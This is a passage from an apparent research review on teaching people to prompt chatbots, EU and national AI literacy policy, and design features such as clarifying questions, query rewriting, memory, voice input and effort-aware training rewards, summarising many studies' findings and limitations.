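Some courses teach students how to write prompts. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, Marwan and Price, 2026) describes a lesson that taught first-year engineering students to get working code from a model. The lesson built up a template in which students state the program's input, its output and how it gets from one to the other, then add an example. Students also learned to cover unusual cases, such as an empty list, and to revise a prompt that had failed.

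AI literacy courses are broader, and often explain how models produce text and why they make mistakes. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop that added practice in judging answers. Pupils discussed common faults in a model's replies, then worked on prompts in small groups. They predicted whether each prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, and revised it or asked a follow-up question if the answer wasn't satisfactory.

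Few people use deliberate prompting techniques. For *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025), Xue, Oh and colleagues recruited 937 American adults in November 2024. Each had a conversation of about five turns with ChatGPT to prepare to discuss a topic, such as vaccines or motorway repairs, with neighbours. The researchers found at least one of eight prompting techniques in 6.2% of the prompts.

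The paper reports that 19.1% of users tried a prompting technique. That figure is 179 people out of everyone recruited, but the share is closer to 24% of the 747 who supplied a usable conversation. The most common technique was giving background information (10.0% of users), followed by asking for references (7.2%). Five people asked ChatGPT to play a role and three gave it an example, although guides to prompting often recommend both. The figure for background information may be too high, because participants could repeat the scenario from their instructions.

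More educated users tried more techniques, but the study doesn't show whether they got better results. Xue and colleagues didn't score the answers for accuracy, and the number of techniques a person used made no significant difference to the style of ChatGPT's replies.

### A lesson for engineers and a workshop for pupils

Tran and colleagues tested their lesson on 55 students, most of whom were not enrolled in a programming course. They randomly assigned whole sessions to either the 45-minute prompting lesson or an equally long lesson on reading code. Before and after the lesson, students faced eight problems that showed only example inputs and outputs, so there was no written question to copy. They had to work out the rule and describe it to a model well enough to get a correct program.

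Scores rose by 10.8 percentage points after the prompting lesson and by 1.1 points after the other lesson. The estimated benefit was about three-quarters of a problem out of eight, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about one and a half problems (p = 0.056). The true benefit may be smaller, because only the prompting group had practised on problems in the test's format. The first author also designed the lesson and taught every session.

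Tran and colleagues suggest that such lessons could help close the gap between students with and without programming experience. Their figures show that this depends on who attends. In their trial, students whose experience was one standard deviation higher solved 0.56 more problems, and the lesson added 0.76. If the lesson helps everyone equally, the gap between two students one standard deviation apart stays at 0.56 when both take it and grows to 1.32 when only the more experienced one does. When only the less experienced one takes it, she overtakes the other by 0.20. Tran and colleagues don't report whether experienced students gained more or less than beginners, so the assumption of equal benefit is untested.

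Clerc and colleagues studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not. Two days after the workshop, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually running GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers had left important facts out of half of the prompts without telling the pupils.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
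|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt with facts missing | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a further question after accepting such a prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop changed pupils' behaviour far more than their marks. Pupils also became better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct, but not significantly better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones. The workshop may therefore have mainly taught them to act on doubts they already had.

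Pupils who hadn't attended the workshop scored 4.3 points lower when they replaced a complete prompt with their own than when they accepted it, presumably because they dropped facts the chatbot needed. Rewriting didn't lower the scores of pupils who had attended. Telling people to be suspicious of a prompt could therefore make their results worse, unless they also learn what a good one contains.

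The study can't show whether weaker pupils caught up. To protect privacy, the researchers collected no background information except pupils' school year. They assigned whole classes by timetable instead of at random, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability from the start. They also left out 19 pupils who didn't finish all six problems, some of whom probably found the work hardest.

Another paper's recommendations imply more support for training than its experiment provides. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), 179 university students taught themselves about language models over three days, some with ChatGPT and some with other resources such as books and videos. ChatGPT helped on average, but students who rated themselves as poor at prompting and checking gained little, and some did worse than they would have without it. Grades and prior knowledge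 did not predict who gained.

Anand and Idan advise employers to offer short courses in these skills, but no group in their experiment took one. They also measured skill by the students' own estimates. Clerc and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.01) between pupils' scores and their views of AI, including how well they thought they knew its limits. In Anand and Idan's experiment, giving some of the beginners a list of essential topics in a suggested order did reduce the spread of results. A chatbot could supply such a list itself, without a course.

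### Better prompts are not the same as better results

A trial can make training look effective by marking the prompts instead of the model's output. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024) compared 40 minutes of training in stating requirements with a standard prompting tutorial. Its overall score averages a mark for the requirements in the prompt and a mark for the model's output. A student who wrote fuller requirements would score higher overall even if the output stayed the same, so only the output mark shows whether the training helped her get what she wanted.

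*The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering* (2024), a field experiment with journalists, separately measured the journalists' experience of working with the model, the accuracy of their texts as marked by an expert, and ordinary readers' opinions of the texts. A prompting course could easily improve one of these and not the others. For example, a journalist who learns to ask for a livelier style may get a more engaging article with the same mistakes.

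Even specialists' prompts don't reliably improve results. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tested two versions of an elaborate medical prompting method on 36 clinical cases with three models. The method helped the models choose relevant diagnostic tests, the task they had done worst on. Its effects on the other four tasks were mixed, and it sometimes made the results worse. A doctor taught this method would also need to learn when not to use it.

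Confidence is a poor substitute for either measure. In Tran and colleagues' trial, students' confidence in using models for programming rose by 35.4 percentage points after the prompting lesson. It also rose by 21.9 points in the other group, which had a lesson on something other than prompting and whose scores barely changed. Instructors who judged the lessons by a feedback form would have counted both as successes.

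Little is known about how long any benefit lasts. Tran and colleagues tested students in the same 90-minute session, and Clerc and colleagues waited two days. *Prompt Coach* (2026) examines the related question of whether people depend on the teaching tool. In the study, software developers write prompts for three programming tasks, learn with an AI tutor, and then write prompts for three more tasks without it. That is a better test than marking prompts the tutor helped to write, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the tutor's effect from the effect of practice. A convincing trial would test people again after several months, with whatever model they were using by then, since some techniques lose their value when models change.

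### What people learn without a course

Most people learn to prompt by using a chatbot. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Show or Tell?*, studied this learning using logs from April 2023 to May 2024 in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used a model to divide each opening message into the request itself, any context, any role the user gave the chatbot, and the remaining words that linked these parts. This let them compare how people asked, even when their requests were quite different.

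They focused on 2,092 people who had started at least ten conversations over more than two weeks. In their first conversation, these users mostly made one or two requests without context. By their twentieth, they more often included context with a request. Context here includes any text for the chatbot to work on, such as an article to summarise, so part of the change may come from people bringing different tasks.

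Their wording also became more fixed. Zhu and colleagues found that as people gained experience, the difference in form between each request and the one before it shrank steadily. It shrank much less when the researchers put the same person's requests in random order, which suggests that people found a form of request they were happy with and kept to it.

The study didn't measure the results, so we don't know whether the form was a good one. Some of these habits were probably as useful as the tenant's opening with "England", but others may have relied on a phrase that made no difference.

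The 2,092 long-term users were also only 11% of the nearly 19,000 people in the data. The comparison leaves out people who tried the chatbot a few times and gave up, and they may be the ones who most needed to learn. Learning by use doesn't require setting aside time for a course, but it favours people with the time and money for repeated failed attempts. A user who pays for each attempt, or who needs several minutes to hear each reply, gets less practice for the same effort.

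### Who has to do the teaching

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act gives part of the responsibility to organisations that develop AI systems or use them in their work. From February 2025, it required them to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating the systems for them. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes a November 2025 proposal to replace the requirement with encouragement.

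The final law kept a weaker duty. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it took effect on 27 July. Organisations must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy. According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, use a standard course or obtain certificates. The regulator advises them to keep records, however, because a lack of AI literacy could count against them if someone comes to harm.

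The duty in Article 4 covers people who work for an organisation, not its customers or the public. If a letting agency in Berlin used a chatbot to answer tenants' complaints, it would have to help its staff learn about the system, but not the tenants who had to make themselves understood by it. Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) cites figures showing that 55% of large firms in the EU used AI in 2025, compared with 20% of all firms with at least ten employees. Employees of large companies are therefore likely to benefit first.

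National programmes reach more people. The British government is working with Google, Microsoft, IBM and others to train 10 million workers by 2030, and people who complete its free online courses earn a digital badge. In May 2025, China's education ministry told primary and secondary schools to teach AI, and Beijing alone enrolled about 1.8 million pupils. Compulsory lessons at least reach children whose parents would never have looked for a course. Neither number measures what people learned, and Interface warns that few tests of AI literacy have been thoroughly checked. It advises against introducing a certificate until there is a sound way to measure the skill.

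Support for students learning to use AI can lag far behind their use of it. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025. About 95% used AI, and 68% thought that understanding it and using it well was essential, but only 48% said teaching staff were helping them develop AI skills for their careers. That figure was 26% among arts and humanities students and at least 44% in every other subject group.

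Students also arrive with different amounts of practice. A third said they had not used generative AI at school, and men were about 12 percentage points more likely than women to have used it there. About a fifth of students from better-off households used AI for coding, and about a fifth used it for data analysis. Among students from households where the main earner did manual work or had no job, the figure was 13% for each. Universities provided AI tools to 38% of students, up from 9% two years earlier. Providing a tool is easier than teaching people to use it, and Stephenson and Armstrong recommend that every student get an introduction to AI on arrival.

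### Training as another cost

The main objection to this is that training also takes time, and the people with the most time and schooling get it first. If each of the 10 million British workers spent two hours on a course, their time would be worth £240 million at the £12 an hour used earlier. A worker who then saved two minutes a week would need 60 weeks to recover her two hours. Employers pay for that time when staff take the course at work, but a carer who takes it at eleven at night has to use her own.

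In *Ensuring AI literacy for all*, Anyogu and McEvoy describe how some students gain an advantage from informal help before they take any course. They imagine two biology students who have the same summary due the next day. A cousin has shown one of them how to use a chatbot's study mode. The other starts after a shift at work, has two children to look after, and isn't sure whether the university allows AI. An optional workshop would probably attract the first student. Anyogu and McEvoy therefore favour demonstrations in class and ready-made prompts, which don't require students to find extra time.

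However, students who are short of time may still be interested. In the student survey, between 23% and 38% of students with paid jobs, depending on their hours, said that improving their AI skills made them more likely to use AI for their studies, compared with 19% of students without jobs. If working students miss a course, its timetable may be a better explanation than their attitude.

Supporters of training can reply that, besides saving time, it protects people from believing wrong answers. The workshop in France gives this some support, since pupils who attended judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. But in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned students in their last year of school to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly, or to a control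 group. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half the time. They followed the wrong advice in 52.1% of cases. The text didn't reduce this, but it did make students ignore correct advice more often.

Longer training doesn't fully protect people either. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. Those given ChatGPT suggestions with serious errors deliberately added showed significantly worse diagnostic reasoning than those given suggestions without errors. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the programme may still have helped. But few members of the public will ever have 20 hours of training, let alone a medical education as well.

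Knowing more about AI can even come with overconfidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. Feedback from a teacher may help, because a teacher can point out when a student has just accepted a wrong answer, which a text or video can't do. Stephenson and Armstrong include a case study of medical students in which those who practised diagnosis with an AI tool and no feedback did worst and were the most confident, while those who also had feedback from their lecturers did best.

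The argument from protection therefore supports courses in which people practise on real answers and find out which ones were wrong, but it is weak for short texts and online modules, which are the cheapest to give to millions of people. Practice with feedback needs teachers, and the schools and employers that can most easily pay for them tend to teach or employ people who are already doing well. Schools could offset this by putting the lessons in the ordinary timetable, starting where pupils have had the least experience.

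Better results can also mean more work for the user. The pupils in France who had attended the workshop were about twice as likely to ask a further question when a prompt had left something out. Among these pupils, those who did so more often tended to write better answers, by about five points out of 20. But the chatbot could have asked for the missing facts itself. Neither Clerc and colleagues nor Tran and colleagues report whether trained people needed less time or fewer messages to get a usable answer. Training may well help people get more from these systems, but there is no good evidence yet that it reduces the work they have to do.

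## What happens when the system does more of the adapting

If courses don't clearly reduce the work of using a chatbot, the system could take over some of it. It could ask for missing facts, reword the request, develop a shorthand with the user, remember her circumstances or let her speak instead of type. Most of these changes have helped some users in tests. They also create new work and new risks, some of which fall on the people who most needed help.

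### Asking before answering

When a request is incomplete, the obvious remedy is for the system to ask the user a question, and models can often tell when they need to. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, the start date of a television series may depend on whether the viewer is in the United States or Britain. Most models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous. But when they were simply asked to answer, no model sought clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer, although the passages could not supply missing details about the user, such as which country they were in.

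These models are now old. They also misclassified many clear questions as ambiguous, so a chatbot that asked for clarification every time would have bothered people unnecessarily.

A short instruction can make newer models ask questions first, at least in medicine. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague or misleading first message and a description that a clinician could use. Doctors wrote four cases, each opening with a few words such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". On 28 July 2026 the researchers sent them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with and without an instruction. The instruction was to begin with the few questions whose answers were most likely to change how urgent the case seemed. The model was also to correct dangerous plans, recommend a suitable level of care and write a summary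 for the patient to read to a clinician.

The first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions in 9 of 12 runs without the instruction, and in none with it. The patient with the sore leg later mentions that one calf swelled after a long journey and that she is on birth control, which together suggest a possible blood clot. By then, all three uninstructed models had suggested treatment for a pulled muscle. When the opening message was "chest hurt", all three asked questions straight away even without the instruction, so the instruction made the most difference when the problem sounded harmless.

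In 8 of the 12 runs, the uninstructed models asked at least three questions relevant to urgency in their first reply. Several of those replies also included the advice, so a patient in pain might stop reading before she reached the questions. The instruction mainly moved the questions ahead of the advice.

The instruction didn't make the models ask the right questions. In another case, a patient with diabetes has skipped his insulin, which can lead to a life-threatening condition, but he thinks he has food poisoning. The researchers ran this case again with a simulated patient who gave medical facts only in reply to questions. Before the script revealed the skipped insulin, the diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. All the models recognised the danger once the skipped insulin was revealed.

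The test had only four cases and ran each once per model and condition, so the 12 runs are not 12 independent results. It included no harmless cases, so it doesn't measure how many needless questions someone with an ordinary stomach bug would face. The models' final advice was usually cautious with or without the instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that the instruction would have prevented harm.

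Patients may not mind being questioned by a chatbot. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 American adults discuss a health question of their own with two chatbots, in random order and without knowing which was which. One was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version that the researchers, who work at Google, had trained to ask for context. Participants rated the second as more helpful, more efficient and better tailored to them. It showed its best answer so far in a panel beside its questions, so people got some help before they had answered them all. That layout may explain part of the preference, and the ratings didn't measure whether the answers were more accurate.

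Questions still take effort, and everyone has to answer them, including people whose first message would have worked. Counting only time, a question is worth asking when

share of users who would get a wrong answer × time a wrong answer costs > time the question takes

Suppose a letter based on the wrong country's law takes the user three minutes to correct. If choosing a country from a list takes five seconds, asking for the country saves time on average when more than one user in 36 would otherwise get the wrong letter. A question about how stern to be might take 30 seconds of thought, so it would have to prevent a wrong letter for more than one user in six to save time. Ten such questions would take five minutes, longer than correcting the letter.

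### Less checking after questions

Besides taking time, answering questions has the drawback of changing how people treat the reply. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or a flat. Half of the people first answered two questions about their preferences, each with two options. Everyone then received answers that the researchers had prepared, and two of each person's three answers broke a requirement in the written brief. For example, one brief required the lock to be installed within a week, but the answer proposed an arrangement that took two.

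| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Average time evaluating it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, though they didn't trust the assistant significantly more. They also asked for fewer changes based on taste (in 11% of cases, compared with 19%), so answering saved them some revision. Only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort.

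But they also missed more mistakes, especially on subjects the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of answers with a mistake on one of those subjects and 43% of answers with a mistake elsewhere. Someone who has just said she wants to fit the lock herself, and then sees a lock she can fit, may feel that installation is settled and overlook the delivery date.

With the questions, people made each decision about 46 seconds faster, not counting the time they spent answering them. Some of the time saved was probably unnecessary rereading, and some was checking that would have caught a mistake. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether the questions themselves or the better-fitting answers made people less careful. Their participants also had no real lock to install, and choosing between two options is easier than composing a reply, particularly for someone with aphasia. They suggest, among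 other things, that the system more thoroughly check the parts of an answer it has asked about, which would put that work on the maker.

### Rewriting the request

Instead of asking, a system can reword the user's message before answering it. Two studies disagree about whether this helps.

*Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025), an Amazon study, compared customer messages to human agents with customer messages to chatbots. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar. The two sets didn't differ significantly in clarity or in how much useful information they contained.

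Even so, blunt messages can cause trouble for a company that trains its chatbot on old conversations with human staff. Zhang and Yu trained a small model to identify what customers wanted, using 13,000 customer messages to human agents, and tested it on 1,357 real messages to chatbots. They then tried two remedies.

The first approach left customers' messages unchanged and varied the training data. The researchers added a blunt and a polished version of each training message, so that a polite request for help with a trip to Paris also appeared as "paris next month. flights hotels?" Accuracy rose by 2.9% relative to the original model. Some of that gain may have come from tripling the number of examples. But variety seems to have mattered too, because training on the blunt versions alone lowered accuracy by 2.6%, even though they were meant to imitate how people write to chatbots.

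The second remedy kept the original model and rewrote customers' messages to resemble its training data. Accuracy fell by 1.9%. Zhang and Yu think the rewriting may have blurred small clues to what the customer wanted.

*Conversational User-AI Intervention* (Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots give better answers when a model first rewrites the user's message. The researchers searched real conversations for signs that an answer had left the user dissatisfied, then had a model rewrite the message that led to it, using the conversation up to that point. When GPT-4o rewrote the messages, answered them and judged the results, it rated the new answer better than the original in about 80% of cases. The figure was 83% in conversations of at least five turns and 78% in shorter ones, probably because longer conversations contain more information about what the user wants.

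The 80% figure overstates the effect of rewriting alone. The judge compared each new answer with the one the user had originally received, not with GPT-4o's answer to the original wording, so some of the improvement may come from using a better chatbot. When a small model, Llama 3 8B, did the rewriting, the new answers won 36% of the time if it also wrote the answers and 59% if GPT-4o did.

The two results are compatible because the studies tested different kinds of rewriting. Zhang and Yu's rewriter changed the style of a customer's first message, which was usually no less clear than a message to a human agent. Sarkar and colleagues used theirs on messages that had already failed to get a satisfactory answer, and it could draw on the conversation. A live system has to either rewrite a message or leave it alone before anyone can tell whether the answer will be satisfactory.

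Sarkar and colleagues also read 100 rewrites to check whether they preserved the user's intent. 74 preserved it well, 21 preserved it partly and 5 mostly lost it. Rewrites that only tidied the structure or cut words usually preserved it. In software requests, the rewriter was more likely to change the intent when it made the request more specific or spelled out a goal, because it had to supply details the user hadn't given. Most of the losses were in writing tasks, often because the rewriter toned down explicit material so much that it became a different request.

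The readers found that the rewriter might have made assumptions in 74 of the 100 conversations, and they judged the assumptions very plausible in 65% of those cases. Plausible assumptions weren't clearly more likely to lead to a better answer. In one conversation where the answer was worse, the rewriter had assumed that the user had Excel 2016. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that early in a conversation a model should ask a question instead of guessing.

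For example, a rewriter given only the six words from the tenant in Leeds would have had to guess her country. Once she corrected the first letter, it could have added "England" to every later request, but never her arrears.

If the system rewrites a request without showing the user the new version, the user can't correct it, as in the picture-copying experiment, where automatic rewriting made people's copies worse. Showing people the new version would let them catch a wrong assumption, but it would also give them more to read.

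### Building a shared shorthand

If a chatbot developed a shorthand with its user, as the pairs did in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's game with paper figures, it would reduce her work without asking her any questions.

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar game, played online, in which GPT-5 was one or both of the partners in some pairs. The pairs described the same ten abstract figures to each other five times, swapping roles as they went. The 109 students who finished the game didn't know whether their partner was a person.

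| Pair | Figures correctly identified, first and last round | Words per description, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81%, then 93% | 20, then 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56%, then 99% | 58, then 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54%, then about 70% | in between, then about 30 |

The researchers also measured how far a pair reused its own wording from one round to the next:

overlap = words in both descriptions ÷ words in either description

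By the last round, this measure was 0.43 for two people, 0.30 for mixed pairs, and about twice the figure for two people when two copies of GPT-5 worked together. The GPT-5 pairs had settled on fixed descriptions that worked but had barely shortened them, perhaps because a long message takes a model none of the effort it takes a person. Mixed pairs also improved but remained far behind.

People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, while GPT-5 tended to describe triangles and angles. When people offered a nickname for a figure, GPT-5 sometimes didn't use it. GPT-5 also reused its wording about as much after its human partner misunderstood a description as after the partner understood it.

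In a second experiment, with 142 people, the researchers told some copies of GPT-5 to use comparisons, write very short descriptions and shorten them further during the game. Its messages became as short as people's, and 59% of its partners thought it was human. Accuracy rose slightly but stayed well below that of two people, and mixed pairs still reused fewer words. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instruction did very well together, so wordiness and an inability to settle on a phrase don't fully explain the mixed pairs' difficulty. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to interpret the figures in similar ways before they can build on each other's descriptions.

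Everyday requests may be easier, because the things people mention, such as landlords and boilers, already have names. The researchers also tested only GPT-5, set to reason briefly, and later models may do better. But the second experiment is a warning to designers who try to reduce the user's work by making a chatbot sound more human. Many people couldn't tell that their partner was a machine, even though they and the machine understood each other less well than two people would have.

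### Remembering the user

A chatbot that can't develop a shorthand can still store facts about its user. That matters most to people who would otherwise have to explain the same access needs in every new chat.

*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Tazike and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. Half of them first described giving the assistant an instruction instead of a diagnosis. One blind user asks it to leave out asterisks because he uses a screen reader. One wheelchair user asks for accessible outings but has never named the condition. Others named a diagnosis because they expected the model to work out what it implied, but it didn't always do so. One participant, who can't stand, told an assistant about having spinal muscular atrophy and then asked about a medicine. The assistant warned against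 standing up too quickly.

Seven of the 12 welcomed memory because it saved them from repeating themselves. Taheri and colleagues argue that memory is an accessibility feature for someone who types slowly, not just a convenience.

The assistants also brought up stored facts when participants didn't want them to. One participant with muscular dystrophy had mentioned that caregivers prepare things in the morning. The assistant now ends every reminder to drink water with advice to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there. It also brings up the participant's diet when asked where to have dinner with a friend. Another assistant recommended the same wheelchair taxi company in every answer about a trip. A third attributed a client's details to the participant who was doing research for that client.

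The assistant didn't always use a remembered fact when it mattered. When the participant with the water bottle once mentioned feeling unwell, the assistant suggested getting up and taking a walk, even though the participant's muscular dystrophy was in its memory.

Participants therefore had to do new work to keep what they disclosed in one context from surfacing in another. One used separate accounts for work and private life. Another regularly asked the assistants what they knew about him or her, found the answers about 90% right and corrected the rest. A third used ChatGPT without an account, to stop it building a picture of her, and explained her conditions again in each session. The interviews relied on what participants remembered. Most participants were experienced users of technology, and people with less experience may have the same problems without noticing them.

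Eight participants discussed having a switch on each message to control what the assistant remembers, and four of them didn't want it. One said she couldn't predict when a fact would be relevant. Taheri and colleagues propose that the assistant mention when a stored fact has shaped an answer and let the user reject it with one action. Only one participant asked for such a notice, so the idea needs testing.

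How much people disclosed depended partly on whom they imagined they were telling. Six found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people. One was happier telling AI than a taxi driver, because drivers had cancelled after learning that their passenger was blind. Three thought mainly of the company that stores the data, and told the assistant less than they would tell someone they trusted. Users also don't choose everything a company stores. In an analysis cited by Taheri and colleagues, ChatGPT had created 96% of 2,050 memory entries from 80 users without being asked.

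### Advice that changes with a diagnosis

Even if a stored diagnosis stays private, it can change the advice a person gets. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) compares the advice six models gave when users did and didn't mention being autistic. The study collected 345,000 responses to everyday dilemmas, such as a tired employee asking whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest.

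They built the dilemmas around 12 common stereotypes of autistic people, such as being introverted or uninterested in romance. They first checked that the models' advice changed when a user claimed the stereotyped trait directly, for example by saying "I have poor social skills". They then tested whether mentioning autism moved the advice in the same direction.

It did so in most of the models for four of the stereotypes. Users who mentioned autism were more often told to avoid social events, confrontations, new experiences and romantic relationships. The researchers interviewed 11 autistic people. Some found such advice affirming, while others called it infantilising and worried that it would keep vulnerable people from meeting their social needs.

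The right advice may well differ for an autistic user who finds noisy bars exhausting, but the models changed their advice about a first date based on the diagnosis alone. A user who states a need, as many of Taheri and colleagues' interviewees did, gives the model the relevant fact and leaves less for it to fill in from stereotypes. But stating a need takes more words than naming a diagnosis, and the user has to know which needs matter.

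Memory could make this worse, because a diagnosis that someone mentions once in a medical question might affect dating advice months later. Neither study tested that. Some 2024 models gave worse answers when a typed biography described the user as a less educated foreigner, but the two studies don't show whether current models react the same way to a stored profile.

### Speaking instead of typing

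Voice input could help people who struggle to type or write, but a voice reveals things about a speaker that are hard to hide. Some newer models process the sound directly rather than a transcript, so pitch and accent can affect the reply. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, tested eight such models on 1,370 recordings in which men and women spoke the same words. For each speaker, the models had to choose the better description from a pair of terms, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant" or "logical" and "emotional".

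The researchers measured stereotyping with a log odds ratio:

log odds ratio = log (odds of a male-typed term for male voices ÷ odds of a male-typed term for female voices)

Zero means the speaker's gender made no difference. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for jobs, at 0.63, which means its odds of choosing the male-typed job were about 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's. When the model read the same words as text, with a man's or woman's name in front, the score was 0.23, or odds about 1.3 times as high. Voice increased stereotyping in every model except GPT-4o Audio, which also refused to say whether a speaker was male or female.

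Three of the eight models showed no significant stereotyping. Models that were poor at recognising a speaker's gender generally showed little stereotyping, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised gender 99% of the time. Developers often test voice models on how well they recognise gender, so they may be rewarding the ability that stereotyping depends on. Eight models are too few to establish this link, particularly as the larger and more capable ones tended both to recognise gender well and to stereotype.

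The task was also artificial, since people don't usually play a chatbot a recording and ask whether the speaker sounds logical. The researchers chose it because they needed men and women to say the same words. They didn't test whether a woman who asks for career advice aloud gets different suggestions from a man, which would measure harm more directly.

Holtermann and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults. Of these, 34% said they would use chatbots more if they could talk to them, but 43.6% said they would avoid a voice system that inferred traits such as gender or ethnicity to shape its answers. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 42.8% were strongly concerned about this, compared with 8.3% of daily users. If companies are open about what their systems infer, voice input may therefore put off some of the people it is meant to attract.

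One possible remedy is to alter the sound before the model receives it. When the researchers lowered the highest-pitched voices to match the lowest, the models chose female-typed adjectives about equally often for both. High voices then get the same treatment as low ones, but that treatment isn't necessarily fair, and nobody has measured whether the models understand the altered speech as well as the original. Developers could instead convert speech to text and discard the sound, but people who stutter would again have to correct the transcript.

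## Whether models should be trained to reduce users' effort

Instead of relying only on features such as clarifying questions and memory, developers could train a model on the result they want, which is a usable answer for little effort. In its simplest form, the proposal is to score each conversation by

reward = task success − w × user effort

where w is how much success the developer would give up to save the user one unit of effort. The effort has to cover the whole conversation, because a long first answer that misses the point looks cheap until the user has to correct it. Developers would also report success and effort separately for different groups of users.

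### A reward that looks ahead

Developers usually reward a model for one reply at a time, which favours answering over asking. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model on how the rest of the conversation might go. Their reward for a conversation is

reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

The tokens are all the text the user reads and writes, λ is the penalty per token, and another AI model rates engagement from 0 to 1. The total penalty is capped at 1 to keep it from dominating the other terms.

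A model playing the user continues the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply, and training favours the replies whose continuations earn the highest reward. In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model immediately wrote code that also put everything in lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model first asked about the user's preferences. A judge that rated each reply on its own for helpfulness favoured the finished-looking code. When the reward took the next two turns into account, the question scored much higher because it led to code that worked.

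In simulated conversations about writing, coding and mathematics, the trained model did an average of 18.5% better than the best alternative. That figure is relative, and the scores themselves were low because the researchers used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. In mathematics, for instance, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

Their study with real people is more informative. Each of 201 online workers wrote a document with the original model, the same model with an instruction to ask questions, or the trained one. Compared with the original, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. People also spent 15.6% less time with it than with the model that was only told to ask questions, which often asked needless ones. Everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study can't show whether people would have finished in fewer if they could stop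 when they wanted.

On a separate test, the training raised the share of ambiguous questions on which the model asked for clarification from 16% to 53%, but it also lowered the share of clear questions the model answered directly from 90% to 72%. One worker complained of having to repeat information the assistant already had. The main results are averages over all participants, so they don't show whether slow typists or people writing in a second language saved any time.

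### Other ways to count effort

Counting tokens treats an easy question and a hard one as equal if they are the same length. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, penalised questions by how hard they were to answer. There was no penalty if the user already knew the answer and had merely left it out. The penalty was 0.1 if the user couldn't answer, and 0.5 if she would have to look something up or investigate. An agent that asked only easy questions earned a bonus of 0.05. In evaluation, the researchers also classed a session as high effort if the agent guessed wrongly without asking anything, since the user would have to find and fix the mistake.

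Sun and colleagues tested the trained agent with 33 people who had programming experience. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other two agents, and people thought it asked about the right number in 79% of cases. Overall they rated it 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the model it started from and 3.79 for GPT-5. But it asked them more high-effort questions than the other agents did, although such questions had stayed rare in training. The simulated user was evidently a poor guide to what people find hard to answer.

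*Collaborative Theory of Mind* gives the penalty in more detail:

reward = task score − 0.01 × effort

effort = 0.5 × turns + 0.1 × user's text + 0.4 × assistant's text

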